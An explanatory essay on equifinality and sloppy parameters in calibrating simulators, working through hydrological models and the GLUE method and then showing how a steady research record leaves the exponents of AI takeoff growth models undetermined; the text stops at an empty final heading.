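# Equifinality and sloppy parameters in simulators, from hydrology to AI takeoff models

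## Calibration and the assumption of a single best fit

In computer modelling, equifinality means that many parameter settings or model structures fit the available data well enough that modellers cannot reject them. Hydrologists adopted the term in the 1990s, after finding that very different descriptions of the same catchment (the land that drains into a river) could reproduce its flow record about equally well. A decade later, physicists and biologists studying chemical signals inside cells found a related pattern. They called a model sloppy when the data fixed a few combinations of parameters tightly and left the rest almost free. Both findings matter to anyone who fits a model to the past to forecast the future, including researchers who now simulate how AI might speed up science and the economy.

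### Simulators, parameters and misfit

A simulator is a computer model that turns parameter values and inputs into a simulated history or forecast. A very small one is enough to show the parts. Treat a catchment as a single tank of water. Rain falls at a rate P, a fraction c of it reaches the tank while the rest evaporates, and the tank drains into a stream at a daily rate k times its contents. If S is the water in the tank and Q the flow in the stream, then

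dS/dt = cP − kS, and Q = kS.

The rainfall series P is the input, and c and k are the parameters. The equations are the structure. They use one tank, though they could have used two, and leave out leakage into deep rock. Simulators used in practice have the same kinds of parts, but more of them. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, the hydrologist Beven (2005) describes an application of MAGIC, a simulator of soil acidification, in which researchers varied 12 parameters at once.

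Modellers usually can't measure c and k directly, because parameters of this kind stand for the average behaviour of a whole hillside, which no instrument can sample. Even quantities that share a name may not match. Beven points out that "soil moisture" in a simulator can be an average over a grid square several metres wide, while a common field instrument averages over a few tens of centimetres. Modellers therefore estimate the parameters by calibration, in which they run the simulator with many settings, compare each simulated history with the record, and prefer the settings that come close.

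"Close" needs a number, and the number is the misfit. Write dᵢ for the i-th measurement and yᵢ(θ) for the simulator's value at the same moment, where θ is shorthand for the whole list of parameter values. The most common misfit is the sum of squared errors:

SSE(θ) = Σᵢ (dᵢ − yᵢ(θ))².

Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, and it makes one large miss cost more than several small ones.

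The formula also has a justification in probability, which Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, set out. Suppose that each measurement equals the simulator's output plus a random error, and that the errors are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. An error of size e then has a probability proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²). Probabilities of independent errors multiply, so the exponents add up, and the likelihood of a setting (how probable the observed record would be if that setting were the true one) is

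L(θ) ∝ exp(−SSE(θ)/2σ²).

The setting with the smallest sum of squares is therefore the setting with the highest likelihood.

The misfit is in an exponent, so the length of the record matters a great deal. If two settings have typical errors of σ and 1.05σ, the difference would be hard to see on a graph. The second setting is about 60% as likely as the first on a record of ten measurements, but less likely by a factor of roughly 10²² on a record of a thousand.

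That conclusion is correct if the errors are independent, Gaussian and nothing but measurement noise. Beven objects that in hydrology they are not. Rain gauges give inaccurate estimates of the rain over the catchment, the equations only approximate the soil, and the size and correlation of the errors change with hydrological conditions. With such errors, a setting that fits 5% worse may describe the catchment just as well as the best-fitting one, but the formula still gives it a weight of practically zero. The result is a very precise parameter estimate, whether or not settings elsewhere in the parameter space fit nearly as well.

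### One setting or every acceptable one

Point calibration means choosing the one parameter setting that fits the data best and forecasting from it alone. It is popular for decent reasons. It takes little computation, gives the user one forecast instead of many, and has theoretical support in the ideal case. In *Think before you fit*, a review of parameter estimation in systems biology, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give the standard result that if the model is right and some fairly mild mathematical conditions hold, the best-fit estimate approaches the true value as measurements accumulate.

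Beven reports that the "optimal" setting commonly shifts when modellers calibrate on a different stretch of the same record, and that it may also shift with errors in the inputs or a different measure of fit. A setting that changes with the choice of years is a poor candidate for the true one. Statistical error bars around the optimum are of limited help, because they describe a small region next to it, and computer searches keep finding good fits far outside that region. A search for the best setting also always returns one, even when every setting is bad.

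The alternative is to keep every parameter setting whose fit to the data passes a stated test. These settings form the acceptable set, and hydrologists call them behavioural. The modeller forecasts with all of them and reports the spread. *The future of distributed models* (Beven and Binley, 1992) turned this idea into a working procedure for catchments called GLUE (Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation). Its premise is that different sets of parameter values may be equally likely as simulators of a catchment.

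In 1968 the geophysicist Frank Press tried to infer the structure of the Earth's interior from 97 of the Earth's vibration periods, the travel times of seismic waves, and the planet's mass and moment of inertia. As Beven recounts it, Press drew random values for 23 depths, set ranges within which the predictions had to fall, and evaluated five million models, of which six passed. He discarded three of these as implausible because their density hardly changed with depth in the deep mantle. The standard Earth model of the day failed the same tests. Point calibration would have returned only one of the five million models, without showing that others had passed or that the standard model had failed.

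The method's weak point is the test, because fits range smoothly from very good to hopeless and any cut-off is partly a matter of judgement. Beven concedes that how to set it remains an open question. A looser cut-off gives wider forecasts. He defends Press on the grounds that the subjective choices were at least explicit, so others could dispute them. That seems a fair but partial reply, since explicit choices can still be wrong.

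Beven cites 1992 work by a University of Arizona group as independent evidence of equifinality, but adds that the group has always rejected the idea and looked for better ways to find the optimum. Beven and the group disagree about what it means when several parameter settings fit almost equally well. If the simulator's structure is correct and its errors are well understood, better algorithms or more data will identify the best setting. But if the structure is only an approximation, there may be no true setting to find, and the top one scores highest partly because it fits the errors in that particular record.

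### Parameters that the data cannot fix

In some models, different parameter values give exactly the same observable output, so even perfect data cannot separate them. This is called structural non-identifiability. In y = a·b·x, only the product ab can be found, because a = 2 with b = 3 gives the same y as a = 1 with b = 6. Such redundancy is easy to build into a simulator by accident. Suppose the owner of the tank model suspects that the rain gauge is off by a constant factor, and adds a correction m that multiplies the rainfall. Streamflow now depends on m and c only through their product, so flow measurements alone cannot determine either one, however accurate they are. Preston and colleagues consider it pointless to try to estimate such parameters. The remedy is to rewrite the model with fewer parameters or to measure something else, such as the evaporation.

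Exact ties can also occur between isolated settings. Preston and colleagues give the example of the sum of two decaying exponentials, exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t). Swapping θ₁ and θ₂ leaves the output unchanged, but a small change to either value alone alters it. A modeller who checks only the neighbourhood of the best fit will therefore find both parameters well determined and miss the equally good fit with the values swapped. Requiring θ₁ to be the larger easily removes the duplicate here, but duplicates can be much harder to spot in a simulator with dozens of parameters.

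Practical non-identifiability is milder and more common. The parameter values could be distinguished in principle, but not with the available data and its noise. In y = 1 + 1/θ, another example from Preston and colleagues, y is 1.01 when θ = 100 and 1.001 when θ = 1,000, so an instrument that reads to the nearest tenth cannot distinguish the two. Better measurements, or measurements under other conditions, would help in this case.

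Whether this matters depends on the forecast. In the last example, someone who only wants to predict y doesn't need to know θ, provided θ is large, because y will be close to 1 anyway. But Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that are unidentifiable and unimportant in the fitted data can become critical when the model is used for prediction.

Under months of near-constant drizzle, the tank's stream settles at Q = cP. The drainage rate k drops out, so a noisy flow record from such a period fixes c but gives almost no information about k. Once the rain stops, the flow decays as exp(−kt). After ten days the stream still carries 61% of its old flow if k = 0.05 per day, but less than 1% if k = 0.5. Both values reproduce the drizzle period equally well. A point calibration would pick one of them, largely because of noise, and produce a drought forecast with no warning that k was uncertain.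 Its forecast for further drizzle would be sound with either value.

### Where the two terms come from

The word "equifinality" came to model fitting from biology. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy observed that in a closed system the starting conditions determine the end state, as the present positions of the planets determine their later ones. Living things are open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings, and they can reach the same end state from different starting points and by different routes. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, illustrates this with the embryologist Hans Driesch's experiments on sea urchins, in which a normal animal grew from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, and from two eggs fused together. Driesch took this as proof of a soul-like force in the embryo. Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system that reaches a steady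 state must behave this way, without such a force.

Von Bertalanffy's programme was circulating well before the 1968 book, and geomorphologists took an early interest. *Geomorphology and general systems theory* (Chorley, 1962), a paper for the US Geological Survey, linked the two fields. Beven explains that in geomorphology, equifinality came to mean that quite different processes and histories can produce similar landforms. Von Bertalanffy had reasoned forwards from many beginnings to one end, whereas a geomorphologist looking at a valley has to start from the end, and the valley's shape alone may not reveal which history produced it.

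Distributed hydrological models divide a catchment into many small elements, each with its own parameters, so they have far more parameters than a streamflow record can determine. *Prophecy, reality and uncertainty in distributed hydrological modelling* (Beven, 1993) introduced the term equifinality to hydrological modelling. Beven judged the application of distributed models to be "more an exercise in prophecy than prediction" and asked for a realistic assessment of the uncertainty.

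The term "sloppy" is more recent. Two of Transtrum's co-authors, the physicists Kevin Brown and James Sethna, introduced it in 2003 for models of the biochemical networks that regulate cells, which have dozens of poorly measured reaction rates. Waterfall (2004), in *Sloppy Modeling of Biological Signaling Networks*, a talk from Cornell University, compares the misfit in such models, plotted over the parameter space, to the Grand Canyon. Many optimisation routines do poorly on a surface of that shape, and Waterfall took the excess of parameters as a reason to study ensembles of models rather than a single maximum-likelihood fit. Hydrologists had already reached a similar conclusion independently.

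Equifinality and sloppiness are different. Equifinality means that a modeller with imperfect data, and perhaps several rival model structures, cannot narrow the candidates down to one. A single model with a fixed structure is sloppy when its sensitivities to different parameter combinations are spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over many orders of magnitude. This can happen even without errors in the data, and Transtrum and colleagues calculate the sensitivities at a point where the model fits perfectly.

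Equifinality and sloppiness can each occur without the other. Two rival simulators, each with two well-determined parameters, may fit a record equally well, which is equifinality without sloppiness. If the data are plentiful and precise enough, they may rule out many of the parameter settings that would otherwise fit in a sloppy model. In practice the two usually occur together, because a large change along a loosely constrained combination of parameters hardly alters the fit, so many settings pass any reasonable test.

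### From rivers and cells to AI

A takeoff simulator is a model of how fast AI capabilities or the economy advance as AI automates research and other work. Its users calibrate it on a short record because no long one exists, then forecast a regime nobody has observed, in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. They are like the hydrologist who has to forecast a drought from a few months of drizzle, except that they have no records of an earlier case from anywhere.

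The best fit to the observed record is weak support for a forecast by itself, since other parameter settings may fit about as well and give different forecasts. Modelers therefore need to check which forecasts hold across all the settings that fit about equally well.

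## How different parameter values produce the same history

An equation simple enough to solve by hand shows how such disagreements between equally good fits arise. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Researchers have since applied it to computer chips, farming, chess programs and AI, and many takeoff simulators contain a version of it.

### The research growth law

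The law relates the speed of technical progress to the research that goes into it:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. By its figures, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive research is overall.

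The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing the law by A, which gives the growth rate g:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β).

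When A doubles and R stays the same, growth falls by a factor of 2^β. With β = 1 it halves, and with β = 0.25 it falls by only 16%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' names for the two effects, "stepping on toes" for λ and "fishing out" for β.

Now let research input grow steadily at a rate n. Taking logarithms turns the growth equation into

ln g = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A.

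If A also grows at a constant rate, then g does not change, so the right-hand side cannot change either. Each year λ ln R rises by λn and β ln A rises by βg, and these must cancel. Therefore

g = λn/β = rn, where r = λ/β.

The ratio r, known as the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the usual shortcut for estimating r, which is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R.

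A modeller with a steady record can recover r this way, but nothing more about λ or β. The constant δ doesn't help, because it adjusts to whatever exponents the modeller picks. For any λ and β with the right ratio, setting δ = gA^β/R^λ at the start of the record makes the curve pass through the observed level of A with the observed growth. Rewriting the growth rate in terms of r shows where the lost information went:

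g = δ (R^r/A)^β.

In steady growth, R^r and A rise at the same rate, so the quantity in brackets stays constant. Because β is an exponent on this constant, its effect can't be distinguished from that of a different value of δ.

### Three settings with one record

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any dataset or published model. Research input grows at a continuous rate of n = 0.3 a year, which multiplies it by about 1.35 each year. A and R both equal 1 at the start, in suitable units. The example uses three settings of (λ, β): (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25).

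All three settings have r = 1, so efficiency grows at 0.3 a year and is about 20 times higher after a decade. The three histories are identical, and even a perfect record a century long would not distinguish them. But with (1, 1), extra researchers are fully productive and new ideas quickly get harder to find. With (0.25, 0.25), extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, but past discoveries do little to make the next one harder. These two effects offset each other as long as research and efficiency rise together.

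Suppose research input suddenly jumps tenfold and then keeps growing at 0.3 a year from the higher level. A has not yet had time to change, so the jump immediately multiplies its growth rate by 10^λ. The rate becomes 3.0 a year with λ = 1, about 0.95 with λ = 0.5 and about 0.53 with λ = 0.25.

In the long run the settings agree again. The faster progress uses up the easier ideas until growth is back at 0.3, and by then R^r/A has returned to its old value. With r = 1, that requires A to be ten times higher than it would have been without the jump. The time this takes follows from the exact solution of the law, which Erdil and colleagues give:

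A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βδ ∫₀ᵗ R(s)^λ ds.

Inserting a research input ten times above its old path, and writing A₀ for the efficiency that the old path would have reached, gives

(A/A₀)^β = 10^λ − (10^λ − 1) e^(−λnt).

The last term is the remaining gap, and it shrinks at the rate λn. It halves every 2.3 years in the first setting, 4.6 in the second and 9.2 in the third.

| Setting (λ, β) | Growth before the jump | Growth just after | A relative to old path after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
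|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.30 | 3.0 | 8.0 times | 9.6 times | 10 times |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 4.6 times | 7.2 times | 10 times |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 2.4 times | 4.0 times | 10 times |

Any of the three settings therefore works for predicting where efficiency ends up. But they give different answers about the next five years, and the historical record provides no reason to prefer one answer to another.

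### When AI does the research

A second change of regime is the one that takeoff simulators exist to study. If AI systems do all the research, then research input depends on A itself. Ord writes AI labour as the computing devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so that R = CA. Substituting this into the law gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C held fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ > β (equivalently, r > 1), stays constant if λ = β, and falls if λ < β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find the same threshold when research labour readily substitutes for computing.

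The three settings above all have r = 1, so they all grow at 0.3 a year after automation, even though they gave different results for the tenfold jump. This match depends on r being exactly 1.

If r is 1.2 instead, research input growing at 0.3 a year before automation gives efficiency growth of 0.36 a year. We assume that at the handover the AI systems supply as much research as the human workforce just did, so growth starts from 0.36. Many pairs of exponents again fit the record, including β = 0.8 with λ = 0.96, and β = 0.2 with λ = 0.24. Growth accelerates in both cases, but the difference λ − β, which determines how fast it accelerates, is 0.16 in the first and 0.04 in the second.

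Ord's method for finding how long an acceleration lasts is to divide each small gain in A by the speed of progress at that level, which gives the time the gain takes, and to add up these times from the present level to infinity. If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, and mathematicians say that it blows up. For the automated research law the total is

t* = 1/(g(λ − β)),

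where g is the growth rate at the start. With λ − β = 0.16 this is 1/(0.36 × 0.16), or about 17 years. With λ − β = 0.04 it is about 69 years. Two settings with the same history and the same r put the blow-up half a century apart.

Ord compares the blow-up at these dates to singularities in physics, which mark the point before which some unmodelled effect must take over. For AI, that effect might be a limit on how efficient software can become, and the equation may still describe the growth well until somewhere near such a limit. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would reach infinity.

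The two settings differ less in when they reach a finite target than in when they blow up. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 12 years with λ − β = 0.16 and about 17 years with 0.04, compared with 19 years if growth had stayed at 0.36. The growth rates at that point differ more, having tripled in the first setting and risen by about a third in the second. If software efficiency could not rise past that level, the second setting would produce little that an observer would call an explosion, even though its r is well above 1.

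All these times are inversely proportional to the starting growth rate. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI's algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it both triple each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.1, which puts r at 1. With r = 1.2 as in the example and a starting growth rate of 1.1, the blow-up would come after about 6 or 23 years. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the ratio of growth rates equals r exactly only while growth is steady, which they do not expect to last if AI starts to speed up its own development.

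Differences in notation can obscure the fact that a record of steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of for this ratio. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates. But settings with the same ratio can have different exponents. In the example, the ratio is 1.2 in both settings, while Ord's exponent is 1.16 in one and 1.04 in the other.

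### Harmless and harmful redundancy

Some sets of parameter values differ only because of the choice of units. If a modeller counts researchers in thousands instead of one by one, R becomes a thousand times smaller and δ must rise by a factor of 1000^λ, but every forecast stays the same, including forecasts of jumps and of automation. The modeller can remove this redundancy by fixing the units.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) contains a less obvious case. In its model, A is an abstract level of technology, and efficiency is a separate quantity proportional to A^η. Because the level of technology can't be observed directly, a modeller could just as well define it as A². Doing so halves both η and β, doubles δ and leaves the path of efficiency unchanged. Tadepalli concludes that the data identify only the ratios λη/β and λμ/β. The first reduces to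 the r used above when A is efficiency itself. In the second, μ describes how quickly better technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do.

Choosing units for A, for instance by setting η = 1, removes the freedom to relabel but does not determine β. In the worked example, A was efficiency measured on a fixed scale from the beginning, and β = 0.8 and β = 0.2 still fit the steady record equally well. This remaining redundancy arises because research input never moved independently of efficiency in the historical record. It is harmful because different values of β give different forecasts once research input does move independently.

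Tadepalli uses the calibration to assess whether a software intelligence explosion (self-sustaining acceleration from better software, with hardware held fixed) would occur at all, and the ratios are enough for that. They are not enough to determine how strong the acceleration would be, which also depends on β. In Tadepalli's model, the growth rate eventually rises by β(r − 1) percent for each one percent rise in A, where r is now the smaller of two returns, one for efficiency and one for the share of tasks that AI can do. With the single r of the simple law, β(r − 1) equals λ − β, the quantity that put the two blow-up dates 52 years apart.

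The tank's drainage rate had the same harmful redundancy after months of drizzle. A modeller can check for this by taking all the settings that fit the historical record equally well and running them under the forecast conditions. If the results also agree there, the modeller can pick one setting by convention without affecting the forecast.

The common convention of setting λ = 1 and estimating only β, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues followed for the American economy in 2020, fails this check. It gives the right r when research and productivity have grown steadily. But if R is a count of researchers, setting λ = 1 assumes that they never duplicate each other's work, so it is more than a choice of units. In the tenfold-jump example, growth rises to 3.0 a year or to 0.53, depending on this assumption.

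### What irregular data can add

To separate λ from β, a modeller needs a period in which research input and efficiency did not move together. A sudden jump in research would be ideal. If R rises tenfold overnight and growth triples, λ is about 0.5, since 10^0.5 is roughly 3. The modeller can then work out β from how growth slows as efficiency catches up. A slump in research would work too, as would a field that starts far below its steady path. The law has three unknowns, δ, λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues note that estimating them takes at least four measurements of A, even without noise. If growth is steady, extra measurements don't help, because each pair gives the same equation.

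Real irregularities tend to be small. Suppose that in the worked example research input rises 20% above its trend and stays there. After a year, efficiency is about 5% above its old path with λ = 1, and a little over 1% above it with λ = 0.25. If efficiency measurements carry errors of 10%, this difference of four percentage points is too small to detect. Waiting longer does not help, because efficiency ends at the same level under both settings, 20% above the old path.

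Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information a nearly steady record contains. If the logarithms of A and R have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of data points for separating the exponents is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². For American productivity and researcher numbers between 1948 and 2014, the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three.

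Their fit to those data gives β = 5.42 with a standard error of about 2.5, and λ = 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8. Within one standard error, λ ranges from 0.51 to 2.15, so under the growth law a tenfold rise in research would immediately multiply the growth rate by anywhere from 3 to 140. The ratio λ/β is much better constrained, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, so the same rise would eventually multiply productivity by 1.6 to 2.0.

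Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of them λ came out negative, meaning that more research slowed progress. The small standard error for r applies only after discarding those six, so it depends on assuming that λ is not negative. The data could not rule out λ = 0 at the usual standard of significance, so the belief that researcher numbers drove American productivity has to rest on something other than these data.

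Computer chess gives more precise estimates. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency climbed, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network, while the number of tests rose and fell. The fit gives β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, with standard errors below 0.1, and r = 0.825.

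Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the simple ratio of growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. But Stockfish was evidently not on the steady path where that ratio is reliable. With the fitted λ, a gap from that path would close at only about 9% a year and take nearly eight years to halve, so 11 years was too short for the ratio to become reliable. The irregular growth that lets a modeller estimate λ and β separately also makes the ratio of growth rates an unreliable estimate of λ/β.

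Irregular data can also mislead because, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge, developers may put in more effort when a field looks promising. If testing rose because a breakthrough was close, part of the progress that followed would have happened anyway, and the fit would overstate λ. Changes in research effort are most useful when their cause is unrelated to the research's prospects, as with a budget cut made for other reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence like this on Stockfish's testing but found none with enough data, so they could not correct the problem.

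Records of AI research are short, and they are so smooth that a modeller has almost nothing from which to estimate λ and β separately. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and they describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. Because of that steadiness, they treat the ratio of growth rates as a reasonable estimate of r.

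## Equifinality in hydrology and the GLUE method

Unlike records of AI research, river records are irregular. Many contain decades of daily flows through storms and droughts, and the rain that drives the river varies independently of the river's state. Hydrologists have found that even these records seldom determine the parameters of their simulators, and since the 1990s they have argued over what forecasters should do about it.

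### Many parameters and one river

The rainfall-runoff problem is to predict a river's flow from the rain on its catchment. Gauges measure the rain and the flow at the outlet, but much of what happens in between is underground. Early simulators had many parameters. The Stanford Watershed Model had about 35 when it included snowmelt, according to *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* (2014), a self-described polemic by developers of GLUE. Some hydrologists suggested that only Norman Crawford, who wrote the model for his doctorate, could really calibrate it.

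In principle, hydrologists could avoid calibration by using distributed models. If the equations describe the physics of water in soil, a hydrologist can measure the soil and enter the values. In *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?* (Beven, 2001), Beven recounts trying this in the 1970s on the East Twin, a British catchment of 21 hectares. His simulator reproduced neither the stream's flow nor the measured water-table levels, and he never published the results.

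This was partly due to crude computing, but also to scale. Hydrologists measure soil in small samples, while an element of a distributed model may be 10 metres to a kilometre across. Suppose half of an element can absorb 10 mm of rain an hour and the other half 50 mm. A storm of 30 mm an hour produces 20 mm of runoff on the first half and none on the second, an average of 10 mm. A simulator that uses the average capacity, 30 mm an hour, predicts no runoff. The parameter therefore has to be an "effective" value, and modellers go back to calibrating it against the flow at the outlet. A distributed model may have thousands of such values.

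### Beven's thesis and the causes of equifinality

Beven's equifinality thesis is that a forecast should take every acceptable representation of a catchment into account. *Towards a coherent philosophy for environmental modelling* (Beven, 2002) makes explicit that the thesis covers equations as well as parameter values. Beven regards equifinality as intrinsic to this kind of modelling and gives several causes.

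Simulators have too many parameters for the information in the data. To test an idea about how a catchment works, a hydrologist has to add a process to the simulator, which adds parameters but usually no new measurements. A short linear formula can often approximate a river's response to rain surprisingly well, and many combinations of soil processes can reproduce a response that simple. Beven attributes the ambiguity to descriptions of the catchment, since the catchment itself responds in only one way.

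Errors in the inputs add to the problem. Simulators commonly predict too little flow when a long dry period ends. If the modeller lets the calibration adjust the rainfall, it can correct this by increasing the rain in the first storms. That may leave too much water in the simulated soil, which the calibration can then correct by reducing the rain in later storms. The simulated flow now fits the measurements, but the adjusted rainfall may be very different from the rain that fell.

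Parameters can hide errors in the model's structure in the same way. The single-tank model from earlier has no leakage into deep rock. If half the rain reaches the tank and a fifth of that leaks away, calibration will return c = 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the model's average flow will still be correct.

The last cause is the mismatch between simulated and measured quantities, such as soil moisture. This mismatch also limits how much extra measurements can reduce equifinality. A well measures the water table at one point, where the soil may differ from the average over the surrounding model element, so matching the well's readings may require a separate local parameter. Beven reports that measurements from inside the catchment have done disappointingly little to reduce equifinality.

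Beven thinks even perfect equations would not solve the problem, because they would still need parameter values for every part of a particular catchment, including the unusual patches of soil that may control how storm runoff begins.

### How GLUE works

Beven and Binley developed GLUE from a 1981 method by George Hornberger and Robert Spear, who sorted simulator runs into behavioural and non-behavioural ones to find out which parameters mattered. A modeller who uses GLUE goes through these steps:

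1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter.
2. Draw thousands of settings at random from those ranges.
3. Run the simulator with each setting on the historical inputs.
4. Score each run against the record with a likelihood measure.
5. Reject every setting that scores below a threshold.
6. Rescale the scores of the survivors so that they add up to 1, and use them as weights.
7. Forecast with all the survivors, sort the forecasts for each date, and read off weighted percentiles, often the 5th and 95th, as prediction limits.

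"Likelihood" has a loose meaning in step 4. The measure can be a formal probability, but modellers have mostly used informal scores of fit. A common one is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σᵢ (dᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²,

where dᵢ is the measured flow, yᵢ the simulated flow and d̄ the average measured flow. A perfect fit scores 1. A simulator that does no better than predicting the average flow every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

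The following numbers are invented. Five settings were scored on a historical record and then used to forecast a flood's peak. The threshold score is 0.7.

| Setting | NSE | Weight | Forecast peak (m³ per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.26 | 90 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 140 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 110 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.24 | 125 |
| E | 0.55 | rejected | 60 |

Point calibration would use setting A and forecast 90. GLUE gives a median of 110 and a range from 90 to 140. The weights are nearly equal, so the result depends mostly on which settings pass the threshold. If the modeller had chosen a threshold of 0.5, setting E would have passed and the range would have started at 60.

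### Reading a dotty plot

A dotty plot shows how runs score across the values of one parameter. Each dot is one run, with the parameter's value on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. If the data determine the parameter, the top of the cloud of dots forms a peak, because no run with a value far from the peak scores well, whatever its other parameters. If the top is flat, good fits occur across the parameter's whole range. Beven shows such plots for six of the 12 parameters in the MAGIC study of soil acidification.

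In *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008) applied GLUE to HYMOD, a rainfall-runoff simulator with five parameters, using five years of daily data from the Leaf River in the United States. They ran 100,000 random settings and accepted the best 1%. In their histograms, which give the same information as the top of a dotty plot, the accepted values of each parameter covered almost its entire range.

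A parameter can affect the output even if its dotty plot has a flat top. Suppose the output depends only on the product of two parameters, each between 1 and 6, and the data require a product of 6. Both plots have flat tops, since any value of one parameter fits if the other compensates. But setting both parameters to 3.5, the midpoint of their ranges, gives a product of 12.25, about twice the required value. Beven therefore insists that the whole parameter set is behavioural, not its individual values, and warns that combining the most common value of each parameter might produce a set that fails the test. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the fit worsens in each direction in parameter space, so it can reveal these combinations, which dotty plots hide.

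The 1% rule that Vrugt and colleagues used is standard practice, but it accepts the best 1,000 settings out of 100,000 even if all of them are bad. It also makes the result depend on the initial parameter ranges. If a modeller doubles the range of each of five parameters, the space of settings becomes 32 times larger. The best 1% must then fill a region 32 times larger too, which has to include worse fits.

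### Limits of acceptability

In his 2005 manifesto Beven proposed a stricter test. Before running the simulator, the modeller decides how far each simulated value may depart from the corresponding measurement. A setting θ is acceptable only if

Qmin(x, t) < M(θ, x, t) < Qmax(x, t)

for every measurement, where M is the simulated value at place x and time t. The limits should cover instrument error and also the mismatch between what the instrument measures and what the simulator calculates. They need not be symmetric. Within them, the modeller can give more weight to settings that come closer to the measurement.

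A parameter set that misses any one limit fails, however well it does on the others. Sometimes every parameter set fails. Beven cites a 1996 test of a distributed model in which every parameter set failed 10 of the 13 limits. In a study of algae in Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, no run of the simplest model passed until the researchers widened their limits by 50%.

Beven considers such failures more instructive than successes because they show which part of the record the simulator can't reproduce. They don't identify the cause, because a good model driven by bad rainfall data may fail too. He therefore recommends testing combinations of parameter settings and plausible rainfall histories. A modeller can also avoid rejecting a favourite model by widening the limits, but Beven requires the modeller to do so openly and give a reason.

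### The statistical objection

In 2006 Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini called GLUE incoherent. Coherence, a requirement of probability theory, means among other things that updating beliefs with the same data should lead to the same conclusion whether the data arrive all at once or in instalments. Nash–Sutcliffe weights fail this test. On the whole record, setting A in the table has 0.85/0.78 = 1.09 times the weight of setting D. If the modeller instead scores ten stretches of the record separately, finds the same two scores each time and multiplies each setting's scores together, A gets 2.4 times the weight of D.

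Mantovan and Todini also found that GLUE makes poor use of the data. Martina and Mantovan (2007) describe it as "not capable of efficiently extracting information from the observations". In *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008) concluded that the method fails to achieve its purpose when modellers use it with an informal likelihood. A conference paper with the same title supports this with a simple linear rainfall-runoff model. Ordinary regression gives the correct uncertainty for a linear model, and GLUE's uncertainty limits generally differed from the regression result.

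A one-parameter example shows how the disagreement arises. Let flow equal c times rainfall plus an independent random error, and let ĉ be the best-fitting value. For any other c, the sum of squared errors is

SSE(c) = SSE(ĉ) + (c − ĉ)² Σᵢ Pᵢ².

Suppose the best score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. GLUE then accepts every c within √(0.2 V/M) of ĉ, where V is the variance of the flow and M is the mean squared rainfall. Neither V nor M shrinks systematically as the record gets longer, so the accepted range stays about the same with 100 measurements or 10,000. The 95% confidence interval from regression extends 1.96 √(0.1 V/(nM)) on either side of ĉ and narrows as the number of measurements n grows. GLUE's range is about 7 times wider than this interval at n = 100 and 72 times wider at n = 10,000.

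If the errors are independent and random, GLUE wastes almost all of the extra information in the longer record. Its 90% limits also need not contain 90% of future observations. Beven accepts this in the manifesto and says that guaranteeing such coverage is not necessarily an aim. He describes a case in which every accepted model errs on the same side, so the limits contain none of the measured values. But a dam engineer who reads "90%" will probably interpret it as a probability.

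### Beven's reply

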